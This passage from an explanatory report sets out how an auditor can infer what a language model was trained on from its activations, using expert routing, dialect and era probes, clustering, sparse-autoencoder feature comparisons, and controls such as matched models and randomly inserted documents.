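Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which provides another internal signal. The feed-forward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If some experts specialise in legal text, a test could identify a document's source from the routing, without examining thousands of activations.

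According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some researchers think experts specialise in broad fields such as coding or biology, while others think they mostly handle surface features and syntax. The paper concludes that experts do narrow jobs, often within one field. In OLMoE, an open model, one expert in a late layer was active inside the formatting commands of LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics, and made closing brackets more likely as the next token. Another completed jargon from the rules of role-playing games. The LaTeX expert would respond strongly to a mathematics preprint, but just as strongly to a forum post with the same commands.

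*RouterInterp* (2026) tested directly whether experts prefer particular sources, using about 10 million tokens from 16 of the Pile's sources. It measured preference by dividing a source's share of the tokens sent to an expert by that source's share of the whole sample. If court opinions made up 5% of the sample and 15% of one expert's tokens, that expert's preference for them would be 3. Most preferences were close to 1 or below it. This agrees with earlier work that the paper cites, in which routing followed syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* suggests that each expert may have many small, unrelated specialities spread fairly evenly across the sources, or that the real divisions may cut across the Pile's labels.

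*GigaChat Family* (2025), which describes a family of Russian-language models, reports a much clearer pattern. The developers counted how often each document used each expert in each layer and divided by the document's length. When they clustered the resulting profiles, documents about sports, cooking, biology and programming fell into separate groups.

These results can be reconciled because *RouterInterp* examined one expert at a time, while the GigaChat profiles combined every expert in every layer over a whole document. Slight preferences in individual experts can add up to a clear difference, just as a gap of 0.2 standard deviations becomes clear after averaging. The labels also differed, since sports and cooking are topics, while a source such as GitHub contains many.

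There is also a limit to what routing can show about a single token. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) used Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, which is about the easiest case possible. A classifier trained to assign single tokens to their language reached only 79%, because digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages.

An auditor can label some experts without running any documents through the model. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, compares the router's weights for each expert with the model's vocabulary and lists the best-matching words. On medical, mathematical and satellite-image datasets, the models made heavier use of the experts whose words suggested those fields. An auditor could use such a list to decide which groups to test for,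 but finding a medical expert does not show which medical texts the model trained on.

### Dialect

The results on dialect vary so widely that they seem contradictory at first. Three other studies can be compared with Sallouh and colleagues' study of Arabic. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) examined the dialects of ten Arab cities in three models built for Arabic. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) compared two styles of English that sociolinguists associate with women and with men. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

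| Study | Varieties | What the researchers examined | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sallouh and colleagues | 26 varieties of Arabic | Single tokens | 15–25% correct | 3.8% |
| Elozeiri and colleagues | 10 Arab cities | One average per city | Nearby cities lie close together | No accuracy measured |
| Van Koevering and Field | 2 styles of English | One average per prompt | 98.8% correct | 50% |
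| Elle | Standard American English and AAVE | The activation where the model answers | 99–100% correct | 50% |

Sallouh and colleagues set the hardest task. Their probe had to identify which of 26 closely related varieties a single token came from, even though many words are the same in several of them. Each token's activation also reflects the words before it, but travel sentences are short and give little context. The researchers cite earlier work showing that many dialectal sentences could plausibly belong to more than one dialect, so even a perfect reader would make mistakes. Given these difficulties, four to six times chance is a respectable result. In a separate clustering analysis, they found the most confusion between neighbouring cities such as Rabat and Fes, or Tunis and Sfax.

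Elozeiri and colleagues took their sentences from the same corpus, but averaged the activations for each city before comparing them. Beirut came out near Aleppo, Riyadh near Jeddah, and Rabat near Tunis. In each of the three models, the largest direction of variation accounted for 43% to 57% of the differences, and in one model it ran roughly from North Africa to the Gulf. Averaging removes most of the quirks of individual sentences, so the averages can show a clear geographic pattern even when single sentences are hard to place. An auditor with a large collection of text from one unknown city could reasonably hope to locate it, but for a single sentence, the table's first row is a better guide to what to expect.

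Van Koevering and Field's task was far easier. There were only two classes, and the probe received an average over the whole prompt. GPT-4 had also rewritten every prompt to make the styles differ, adding hedges, tag questions, words such as "we" and adjectives such as "lovely" to one version and removing them from the other. The 98.8% figure, at layer 5 of a 28-layer Llama model, therefore measures how well the probe detects deliberately inserted markers. Natural writing would contain fewer of them. In one collection of real prompts, the researchers found hedges in about 5% of full sentences and tag questions in under 1%.

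The same probe performed at chance on the token embeddings, before the first layer. This is puzzling because an average of embeddings ought to reflect added words like "maybe". The embedding values may have been too small for a probe with a fixed penalty on its weights, in which case the probe failed to detect information that was there.

The task in Elle's study was again easier because it had only two classes. The same problem appeared in both dialects, so topic could not explain the probe's accuracy. Elle also tested whether the probe was merely detecting how the tokenizer splits nonstandard spellings. Feeding the models text one character at a time reduced accuracy in most of the nine models, but never to below 86%.

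Elle measured how similar a model's activations were for a standard text and an altered copy, where the alteration was a dialect, a translation, or random damage such as swapped or missing letters. The similarity curve had much the same shape for all of them, so it did not distinguish dialect from the other alterations. Similarity started low, rose quickly through the middle layers and fell again near the output. At the last layer, the dialect versions generally stayed closer to the original than the others did.

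The similarity to noise was clearer in the gradients. Elle compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The standard English and AAVE versions of a problem scored 0.35, almost the same as the 0.36 for a text and a copy missing 15% of its characters. Two different problems in standard English scored 0.57, perhaps partly because they shared the benchmark's wording and layout. A training step on an AAVE text would therefore move the parameters in a rather different direction from a step on the standard English version.

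A probe trained only on AAVE and standard English might learn to detect departures from standard spelling. An auditor can check for this by testing the probe on copies of the standard texts with corrupted spelling. If the probe labels those copies as AAVE, it isn't specifically detecting dialect.

### Using a dialect direction

Elozeiri and colleagues also tested whether dialect directions affect what a model writes. They subtracted the average activation for standard Arabic from the average for a dialect, and added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. For comparison, they amplified neurons that were active mainly for particular dialects.

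The neurons made up less than 1% of those available and captured only 5% to 21% of the dialect direction. Amplifying them strengthened some dialects when the prompt was already in dialect, but failed completely when the prompt was in standard Arabic. Adding the full direction produced dialect from standard prompts, though unevenly. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards output in the right dialect, one model reached 0.29 for Moroccan and 0.05 for Saudi, and the other scored lower throughout. Human judges found that steering one of the models towards Moroccan made its writing less fluent. Dialect in these models is mostly spread over many neurons, so a search for single dialect neurons, like the French neuron in Pythia, would miss most of it.

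Information that a probe can read may not affect the model's behaviour. In each prompt, Van Koevering and Field gave the model a name to sign off with. A probe identified the gender associated with the name 72% of the time, but the name had no significant effect on any measure of the response. The style of the prompt did have an effect, and the version with hedges and tag questions tended to get plainer and less formal replies.

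They then replaced the activations of one version with those of the other, one layer at a time, and found that swapping early layers changed the output most. This doesn't isolate the effect of the style direction, because swapping a whole layer replaces everything that differs between the two prompts. Steering along the style direction did add hedging, but only within a narrow range of strengths. At higher strengths, the output lost coherence.

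### Register

There is little evidence about register inside models. Gurnee and colleagues' patent neuron could equally be evidence for source or register, because patents have a very distinctive register. Van Koevering and Field describe their two styles as registers, but both consist of requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. Elozeiri and colleagues noticed a direction of variation that did not follow geography and thought it might reflect formality, but they did not test this. None of these studies tests whether a probe can distinguish a wide range of registers, such as news, conversation and instructions, when topic is held fixed.

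More is known about the registers that models can write. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, had seven open models produce conversation, academic prose, instructions, fiction and news. They counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in each text and compared the results with human writing. Every model differed from people in every register. Which model came closest depended on the register, and larger models were not consistently closer. The study measured the models' writing, not their activations, which might distinguish news from fiction even in a model that writes unconvincing news.

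The 67 features would still be useful in a probing study. An auditor could use them to check that two groups differ in register, or to find out how much of a probe's success simple word counts can explain.

### Era

A document has at least two dates, the date it was written and the date of the events it describes. They often coincide, which makes them hard to separate. A probe that dates newspaper articles correctly might be using the prose style, or just the names of politicians.

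Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, but they can't test it with their data, the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, because each address is about the year it was delivered. They subtracted the vectors of early speeches from those of late ones to get a direction, then ranked the other speeches along it. They also repeated the analysis within each party to avoid mistaking a change of party for a change over time.

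A second dataset contained newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025. This test included a control in which the "early" and "late" examples were chosen at random, which should produce no ordering. The method recovered a meaningful chronological order, but the news changed over those years, so the order may reflect only events and not changes in how people write. The vectors were also the final output of commercial embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search, rather than activations from inside a model that generates text.

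To separate the date a text was written from the period it describes, an auditor could train a probe on ordinary texts and test it on texts where the two differ, such as a Victorian novel set in the Middle Ages or a recent history of the 1850s. If the probe assigns the recent history to the nineteenth century, it is detecting subject matter. Many digital copies of old books also come from scans and contain misread characters, so a detector of "Victorian prose" may partly be detecting scanning errors.

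*Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of era in activations. The researchers divided English into Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern, divided Chinese similarly, and compared the average activations for each period in four open-weight models. In a two-dimensional map of one model, the periods of each language formed a smooth curve in chronological order instead of separate clusters. Steering towards Early Modern English made the model produce words such as "thou" and "hath".

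However, the points on that map came from text the models wrote when instructed to imitate each era. They show how a model represents its own imitation of the past, which may differ from how it represents a real document. The researchers did collect about 90,000 tokens of authentic text for each language and era, which they combined with the imitations for some of the steering. The eras are also very broad. Modern English starts in 1700, so it includes both Victorian novels and recent forum posts.

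An and colleagues tried to separate archaic style from knowledge of a period. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning in different historical styles, found the main directions in which the activations differed, and removed those directions from the vector for each era. What remains should depend less on words like "thou". It could still contain aspects of style that the pairs did not cover, so calling it period knowledge requires further evidence.

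Behavioural tests provide stronger evidence that the era of the training data matters. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and measured how much probability each model gave to the authentic answer compared with false or anachronistic ones. On fill-in-the-blank questions, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on historical text preferred the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its web-trained counterpart of the same size. They did not examine activations, so we don't know whether a probe would date a page more accurately using the historical model's activations than the web-trained model's.

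## Finding groups that nobody has labelled

A probe can find only the groups that the auditor thought to look for. To find other groups in a collection of documents, the auditor has to work without labels, usually by clustering the documents' activations and then reading examples from each cluster to work out what they have in common.

### The procedure

The auditor first chooses a layer and averages each document's activations into one vector. Scaling every vector to the same length often helps, because the clusters then depend on the vectors' direction rather than their size. Principal component analysis, or a similar method, then reduces each vector from thousands of numbers to a few dozen. This speeds up the clustering and removes many small variations, but, as in probing, it may discard a useful direction.

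Clustering can be hard or soft. k-means is a hard method, which puts each document in exactly one cluster. A Gaussian mixture model is a soft method. It treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread, and gives every document a probability of belonging to each one. A sentence from a law about medicines might get 0.6 for one cluster and 0.4 for another.

Both methods need the number of clusters, k, in advance. A common guide is the silhouette score. For one document, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

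s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A document with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. A score near 0 means the document lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to the other cluster than to its own. The auditor tries several values of k and keeps the one with the highest average score.

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) applies this procedure to language models' solutions to mathematics problems. It scales the vectors, reduces them to 20 dimensions, scales them again and runs k-means from 10 random starting points, with k between 5 and 12. It clusters each model and each source of problems separately, so differences between sources can't create the clusters.

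The paper then validates the clusters by testing whether their geometry differs from chance and whether examples from one cluster share a way of reasoning more than other solutions from the same source do. It also tests whether changing the approach a prompt calls for affects the cluster more than rewording the prompt does. An auditor could adapt this last test. For example, if a cluster seems to contain legislation, a page of a novel rewritten as a statute should move into it.

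The final step is to repeat the clustering with different random starting points and document samples, and on neighbouring layers. The adjusted Rand index compares two clusterings by checking, for every pair of documents, whether both put the pair together or both keep it apart. It corrects for chance, so unrelated clusterings score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

### Five domains without labels

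In a classic 2020 demonstration, Aharoni and Goldberg took 2,000 English sentences from each of five domains: software manuals and interface text (IT), translations of the Koran, film subtitles, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and European Union legislation. They averaged each sentence's last-layer activations and fitted Gaussian mixtures to the averages. The table shows how many sentences from each domain fell into each of five clusters when the model was BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. Each cluster is named after its most common domain.

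| Domain | IT cluster | Koran cluster | Subtitles cluster | Medical cluster | Law cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 1,927 | 0 | 55 | 16 | 2 |
| Koran | 4 | 1,767 | 225 | 0 | 4 |
| Subtitles | 47 | 21 | 1,918 | 9 | 5 |
| Medical | 340 | 0 | 82 | 1,413 | 165 |
| Law | 206 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1,726 |

Purity measures how well clusters match known groups. For each cluster, count the documents from its most common group, then add up these counts and divide by the total number of documents:

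purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ,

where nₖⱼ is the number of documents from group j in cluster k. Here the largest counts are 1,927, 1,767, 1,918, 1,413 and 1,726, which add up to 8,751 out of 10,000, a purity of about 0.88.

A single purity figure doesn't show how much individual clusters differ. The medical cluster contains only 71% of the medical sentences, while the IT cluster contains 96% of the IT sentences and nearly 600 non-IT sentences. Purity also rises as clusters get smaller, and reaches 1 when every document has its own cluster. *Evaluation of clustering*, part of a 2008 textbook, therefore recommends normalised mutual information for comparing different values of k, because it accounts for the number of clusters. In the textbook's example of 17 documents in three clusters, purity is 0.71 but normalised mutual information is only 0.36. Unequal group sizes can also inflate purity.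 If 95% of a corpus comes from one source, even a random clustering has a purity of at least 0.95.

Aharoni and Goldberg compared several models, with and without first reducing the vectors to 50 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA). The table gives purity in percent.

| Model | k = 5, with PCA | k = 5, without PCA | k = 15, with PCA | k = 15, without PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.7 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 86.4 |
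| RoBERTa-large | 80.6 | 69.9 | 89.9 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 | 70.3 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 41.5 |
| word2vec | 53.7 | 45.9 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

The GPT-2 row is the most relevant to an auditor today, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, as most current language models do. BERT and RoBERTa use the whole sentence at every token, which may be why their clusters were cleaner. Applying PCA to the same GPT-2 activations before clustering raised purity from 38% to 70%, so a poor clustering is weak evidence that a model doesn't separate the groups.

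Word2vec gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so averages of its vectors reflect little besides vocabulary. They still reached 76% purity with 15 clusters, so much of the difference between these five domains is in their words. The language models' contribution is their improvement over that result. A topic model fitted only to the 10,000 sentences reached 24% with five clusters, barely above the 20% minimum for five equal groups.

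The misplaced sentences were short, averaging 11.6 tokens compared with 20.5 overall. More than half of those in the IT cluster contained numbers. Those in the subtitles cluster often contained a question mark or a personal pronoun, like "What is Avonex?", which comes from a medical document. Other sentences were grouped by their apparent subject. "Oxygen supply at 50%." is a subtitle, but it joined the medical cluster. So did "Automatic Red-Eye Removal", which describes a photo-editing tool.

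### Sentences and whole documents

If short texts cause many of the errors, longer texts should produce fewer. Del, Korotkova and Fishel (2021), in *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains*, tested this with translation models they had trained on parliamentary speeches, medical documents, subtitles and legal texts. They ran k-means with four clusters from ten random starts and kept the run with the least variance within clusters. On test sentences, purity was 71% for an English–Estonian model and 72% for a German–English one. When they averaged the sentence vectors in each document and clustered the documents, purity rose to 99% and nearly 100%.

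At sentence level, one cluster consisted of short sentences, averaging about four tokens. Del and colleagues suggest that averaging over a document either cancels such shallow differences and leaves the topic, or makes a domain's typical vocabulary easier to detect. The second explanation resembles how a probe improves by averaging many weak clues.

The researchers also tested XLM-R, a general language model covering 100 languages. Its clusters matched the domains less well than the translation models' clusters did, with about 50% purity on sentences and 70% to 95% on documents. This comparison can't show whether the translation models did better because they had trained on these corpora, since the two kinds of model also differ in task and design. The researchers also chose which layer to use by checking purity against the known domains. An auditor with unlabelled documents can't do this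 and should expect somewhat worse results.

### Groups inside a group

An auditor may want to know whether a labelled group, such as everything a developer labelled "legal", contains smaller groups that nobody has labelled. Image researchers have studied this problem closely because they can train a classifier on broad labels and then check whether its activations separate the narrower classes within them.

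Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained some of their networks on 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. The flowers class, for example, included roses and tulips. Although the labels didn't distinguish the subclasses, the networks' activations did, generally more so in deeper layers. Across more than 500 networks, including some trained on other labels, those whose activations varied more within a class tended to classify new images better. A network can evidently benefit from learning distinctions that are absent from its labels, much as a language model benefits from distinguishing sources.

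Some subclasses are easier to recover than others. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, also trained networks on broad classes and then clustered the images within each class. When the classes followed a natural hierarchy, so that similar things shared a label, the clusters matched the true subclasses poorly. The match was much better when they assigned subclasses to classes at random, so that one label could cover unrelated things. They suggest that a network has to learn separate features for subclasses with nothing in common, whereas similar subclasses can share features. If the same holds for text, it should be easy to separate statutes from subtitles filed under the same label, and hard to separate two archives of court judgments.

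Vision transformers gave less distinct subclasses than an older type of image network. Training with squared error instead of the usual loss also made subclasses less distinct in the last few layers. Linear probes improved almost steadily with depth, but clustering didn't, so the best layer for a probe may be a poor one for clustering.

More worryingly, three training runs of the same network produced clusters that matched the true subclasses about equally well but grouped the images very differently. The main exception was the last few layers of the networks with shuffled classes, where the clusters were also most accurate. Two clusterings can therefore have similar purity without agreeing, so the auditor has to compare which documents are in each cluster.

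Nguyen and Kornblith also describe how other researchers clustered chest X-rays and found that many of the images labelled as showing a collapsed lung contained a chest drain, which treats the condition. A classifier could score well by detecting the drain and still be useless for diagnosing new patients. The drains were unlabelled, so nobody could have trained a probe for them in advance.

### Where clustering fails

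Clustering groups documents by whatever varies most, which is often topic or length. Matching the documents on both helps, as it does with probes, but some unwanted variation will remain.

k-means also returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any. Suppose a collection runs evenly from very formal to very casual writing, with no gap anywhere. With k = 2, the program divides it near the middle, and reading examples from the two ends will seem to confirm that there are two kinds of document. The silhouette score can't reveal the mistake, because it is undefined for a single cluster. A better check is to generate artificial vectors from one bell-shaped cloud with the same average and spread as the real ones, and cluster them in the same way. If the real data do not score clearly higher, there is little evidence of separate groups.

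Small groups tend to disappear inside large ones. In k-means, a group gets its own cluster only if this lowers the total squared distance more than splitting a larger group would. Take n ordinary documents in one bell-shaped cloud, with standard deviation σ along its widest direction. Splitting the cloud in half lowers the total by about 0.64nσ². Giving a separate cluster to m unusual documents, at distance d from the cloud's centre, lowers it by about md². The unusual documents win only if

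d > 0.8σ / √(m/n).

If a group makes up 1% of the collection, it must lie about 8 standard deviations from the centre for clustering to separate it. A probe trained on labelled examples could separate it almost perfectly at half that distance. For a group that makes up 0.01%, the required distance is 80 standard deviations. Increasing k helps only after the program has made the splits among ordinary documents that reduce its error more. Purity won't reveal that the group was missed, because merging a 1% group into a larger cluster lowers purity by at most one percentage point.

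### Comparing datasets feature by feature

Sparse autoencoders can avoid some of these problems. They split activations into separate features, so an auditor can compare two collections one feature at a time instead of relying on a single distance that combines all their differences.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a set of tools on this idea. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record which of an autoencoder's 65,536 features fire anywhere in it. To label a feature, another language model compares ten phrases in which it fires with ten in which it doesn't. The difference between datasets A and B on one feature is then

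(share of documents in A where it fires) − (share of documents in B where it fires).

If a feature for numbered clauses fires in 600 of 1,000 laws and 50 of 1,000 subtitle files, the difference is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The features with the largest differences describe how the datasets differ. The method counts documents instead of averaging over tokens, so a long document counts even if the feature fires in only one of its paragraphs.

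The researchers first tested the method on data where they already knew the difference between the groups. One test used film descriptions from different genres, and the other used a model's answers to the same questions in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related property and 0 otherwise. The averages were 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. These are good scores, but giving half marks for related properties is generous. For an "organized" tone, one of the top features was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

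The autoencoder method also found larger differences on average, as counted by a judge model, than language models that read pairs of documents and proposed differences. Those baselines used two to eight times as many tokens. On unlabelled data, the autoencoder method found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models.

The same features can reveal groups within a single collection. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance predicts, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

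NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j),

where p(i) is the share of documents in which feature i fires and p(i, j) is the share in which both fire. It is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that only ever occur together. If two features fire together in 10 documents out of 1,000 and nowhere else, their score is ln(0.01/0.0001) / −ln 0.01, which is exactly 1. The group's small size doesn't count against it, as it would in k-means.

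To test this, the researchers hid 10 artificial texts among 990 from the Pile. Some were Croatian texts full of emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The method found the odd combinations, while a language model asked to look for correlations found them only when the documents were in certain orders. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary Pile documents, question-and-answer features occurred with software features, and biographical features with category labels. Reading the documents showed that the first pair came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange and the second from Wikipedia articles. Both sites are major sources of the Pile. The method's weakness is the number of candidates, since 65,536 features form about two billion pairs. The researchers discard pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", but someone still has to read the rest.

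An auditor can also partly control what the clusters reflect by choosing which features to use. When Jiang and colleagues clustered solutions to school mathematics problems with ordinary text embeddings, the clusters reflected subject matter, such as money or time. When they kept only the features labelled as related to step-by-step reasoning, the clusters reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". An auditor looking for registers could keep only features for formality, address and sentence structure.

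These results describe the documents, not the model under audit, and would be the same if that model had never processed any of them. The researchers use Llama 3.3 to read the documents and point out that one reader model is enough, whichever model wrote the text.

### How far to trust the features

A comparison of this kind can find only differences for which the autoencoder has a feature. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026), which compares image collections, adds a second method to find differences the autoencoder misses. It trains a small classifier to tell the two collections apart, selects the few images the classifier assigns most confidently to each collection, and has other models describe them. The benchmark contains pairs of collections that differ in at most about 5% of the images. For example, both might contain many dogs, but only one has dogs on surfboards. The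 autoencoder's descriptions had an average similarity to the true difference of 0.55, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method based on captions, and they got no worse on average as the differing images became rarer.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns can change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Two runs shared 42% of their features on a small Pythia model and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 features. The unshared features could still be meaningful. One run had a feature for the wording of disclaimers, licences and court documents, and its label predicted well where it fired. Its counterpart in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. An auditor looking for legal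 text could therefore find a clear feature for it in one autoencoder but not in another.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as word fragments. The unstable features of different runs also covered much the same region of the activation space, so the runs seem to divide up the same information in different ways. Autoencoder size may explain part of the gap between 75% and 30%, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in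 larger autoencoders, and Gerasimov and colleagues used only 16,384 features.

Whether an autoencoder's features are repeatable also depends on how much data it was trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on few activations with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens. For one common design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet even the one trained on the least data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee repeatable features. They recommend checking reproducibility before relying on individual features. When comparing datasets, this means repeating the comparison with a second autoencoder and keeping the differences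 that appear with both, even if the features that express them have different labels.

### From clusters to the corpus

An auditor without the training corpus can cluster only documents collected elsewhere, so the cluster sizes reflect that collection. The five domains in Aharoni and Goldberg's experiment were equal in size because the researchers took 2,000 sentences from each. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, yet its activations separated European Union law from film subtitles. A clean cluster of legislation therefore doesn't show that the model's developer collected any legislation.

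An auditor who has the corpus can estimate its make-up from cluster sizes, but only roughly. In the BERT table, each domain supplied 20% of the sentences, but the IT cluster contained 25% of them and the medical cluster 15%. Clusters also may not match how the developer gathered the data, since one source can contain many kinds of writing.

The opposite problem arises when two sources contain the same kind of text. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) presents a method for estimating the mixture of sources a model was trained on. On the LLaMA mixture, the method was 95% accurate when it treated Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and C4, a filtered selection from that archive, as one category. Accuracy fell to 42% when it estimated them separately. The developer treated them as two datasets with different filters, but their text is too similar for a classifier to tell apart. Clustering has even less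 information to use, because it has no labels to learn from.

Explaining why a group exists usually takes records as well as activations. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune the model Tulu-3, and found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The examples turned out to be mathematics problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When the researchers gave Tulu-3 new problems, it produced the phrase too, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for programming questions. A comparable model from Meta never produced it. The activations led the researchers to the group, but the reason for it was in the Tulu-3 paper, which showed that the developers had put the phrase into the formatting instructions for the model that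 wrote those examples.

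## Telling a trace of training from a property of the text

Suppose the auditor's probe identifies legislation correctly 92% of the time, but the developer denies having collected any. The probe's accuracy can't settle the dispute, because the probe can succeed either when the text itself reveals its group or when training on that group has changed the model's parameters, and only the change in the parameters is a trace of training. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can try to classify the texts without the model, repeat the test with another model, or test on texts that don't reveal their group.

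### The controls

The easiest control is to assign the labels at random, retrain the probe and test it on new documents, where accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has a fault, such as extracts from one document appearing on both sides of the split. Passing this test rules out such a fault, but it isn't evidence that the original probe detected a trace of training rather than a property of the text.

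In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate members from non-members, using shuffled labels and a text-only baseline as controls. The baseline used word frequencies and simple text statistics. For Qwen2-7B, on a benchmark whose members are older than its non-members, the best probe had an AUC of 0.78, well above the baseline. On two sets of examples from the fine-tuning data of the model Tulu 3, with other examples held out as non-members, the AUC reached only 0.55 and 0.61. The models and the kind of training also differed, but part of the gap may be because a large language model picks up signs of a text's date that word frequencies miss. A probe can beat a weak baseline just because the model processes the text better, so the baseline should be the strongest text classifier available to the auditor.

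An untrained network has the same design as the model but random parameters. Its activations still depend on the words in the document, so a probe trained on those activations may recognise legislation. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used untrained networks as a control when they probed Pythia models at different points in pretraining for facts such as whether a sentence's subject was plural. They also trained probes on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. If a probe works better on the trained model than on the untrained one, training helped the model represent the distinction. But training on novels and news alone may have been enough to teach it what legislation looks like.

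To tell whether a classifier is detecting a trace of training or a property of the text, an auditor needs a comparable model that did not train on the group. Liu and He (2024) made this comparison with images in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. They trained a linear classifier on a network's activations to identify which of three large image collections a picture came from. The classifier was right 78.4% of the time when the network had trained on the three collections without being told which was which, and 76.2% of the time when the network had trained only on a different collection. Guessing would give 33.3%, so about 43 of the 45 percentage points above chance did not depend on training on the three collections. Even the remaining two points may reflect better general features rather than memory of particular images.

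Comparable language models are hard to find because public models usually differ in size, design and data at once. *Hubble* (2025) provides a set of them. Its core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and each comes in a standard version and a version with extra text inserted into the training data. In some other models, the inserted text appears only in one half or one quarter of training. An auditor can test a detector on these pairs before using it on a model that has no matched counterpart.

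### Assigning texts at random

If a coin flip decides which of two documents goes into the training data, nothing in the text can predict the result. Liu and He showed the same for images by drawing three "datasets" at random from a single collection. A network could memorise which dataset each of several thousand training images belonged to, but on new images it was right only about a third of the time.

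In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the official pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, a language model, with a few changes. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how hard they were for the model to predict. They randomly assigned one document from each pair to be inserted into the training data and held out the other. They compared their run with the developer's own, which used the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents.

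Random assignment does not make two groups comparable if they are then prepared differently. In one part of the experiment, the inserted papers came from LaTeX source files, while the text of the held-out papers came from PDFs. The developer's model, used for comparison, had not trained on the inserted copies, yet its likelihoods separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers put both groups in the same format, the AUC fell to about chance, at 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF. Without the comparison model, they could have mistaken a difference in file format for a trace of training.

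The experiment also showed why a comparison model is not enough by itself. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers on arXiv, a preprint archive. The new model also became better at predicting arXiv papers that neither model had trained on, by 0.0421 nats per token (the nat is the unit of loss used throughout). Training on the text itself added only a further 0.0232 to the improvement. An auditor who compared the two models on a few arXiv papers could therefore conclude that the new model had trained on them when it had trained only on similar papers.

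The held-out documents correct for this. For any score, whether a likelihood or the output of a probe, the auditor can calculate

effect = (change for inserted documents) − (change for held-out documents),

where each change is the score from the model under test minus the score from the comparison model. If a probe's score rises by 0.30 for inserted laws and by 0.25 for similar laws that were held out, only 0.05 is due to training on those particular laws.

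Banaei and colleagues measured likelihoods. Dai and colleagues applied the same subtraction to activations, using the model before fine-tuning as the comparison. After the model was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, a linear probe could recover more information about the next token from its activations. The gain was larger for problems used in training than for other problems, and the difference grew with the number of passes over the data.

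### Fingerprints of web corpora

Random assignment is rarely possible with existing corpora, which can differ in ways that few people would notice. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied seven open corpora, all derived from Common Crawl. The developers of each corpus extracted text from web pages, filtered out unsuitable pages and removed duplicates. Some also used a trained classifier to select better pages. No corpus was restricted to a single subject, although one favoured educational text.

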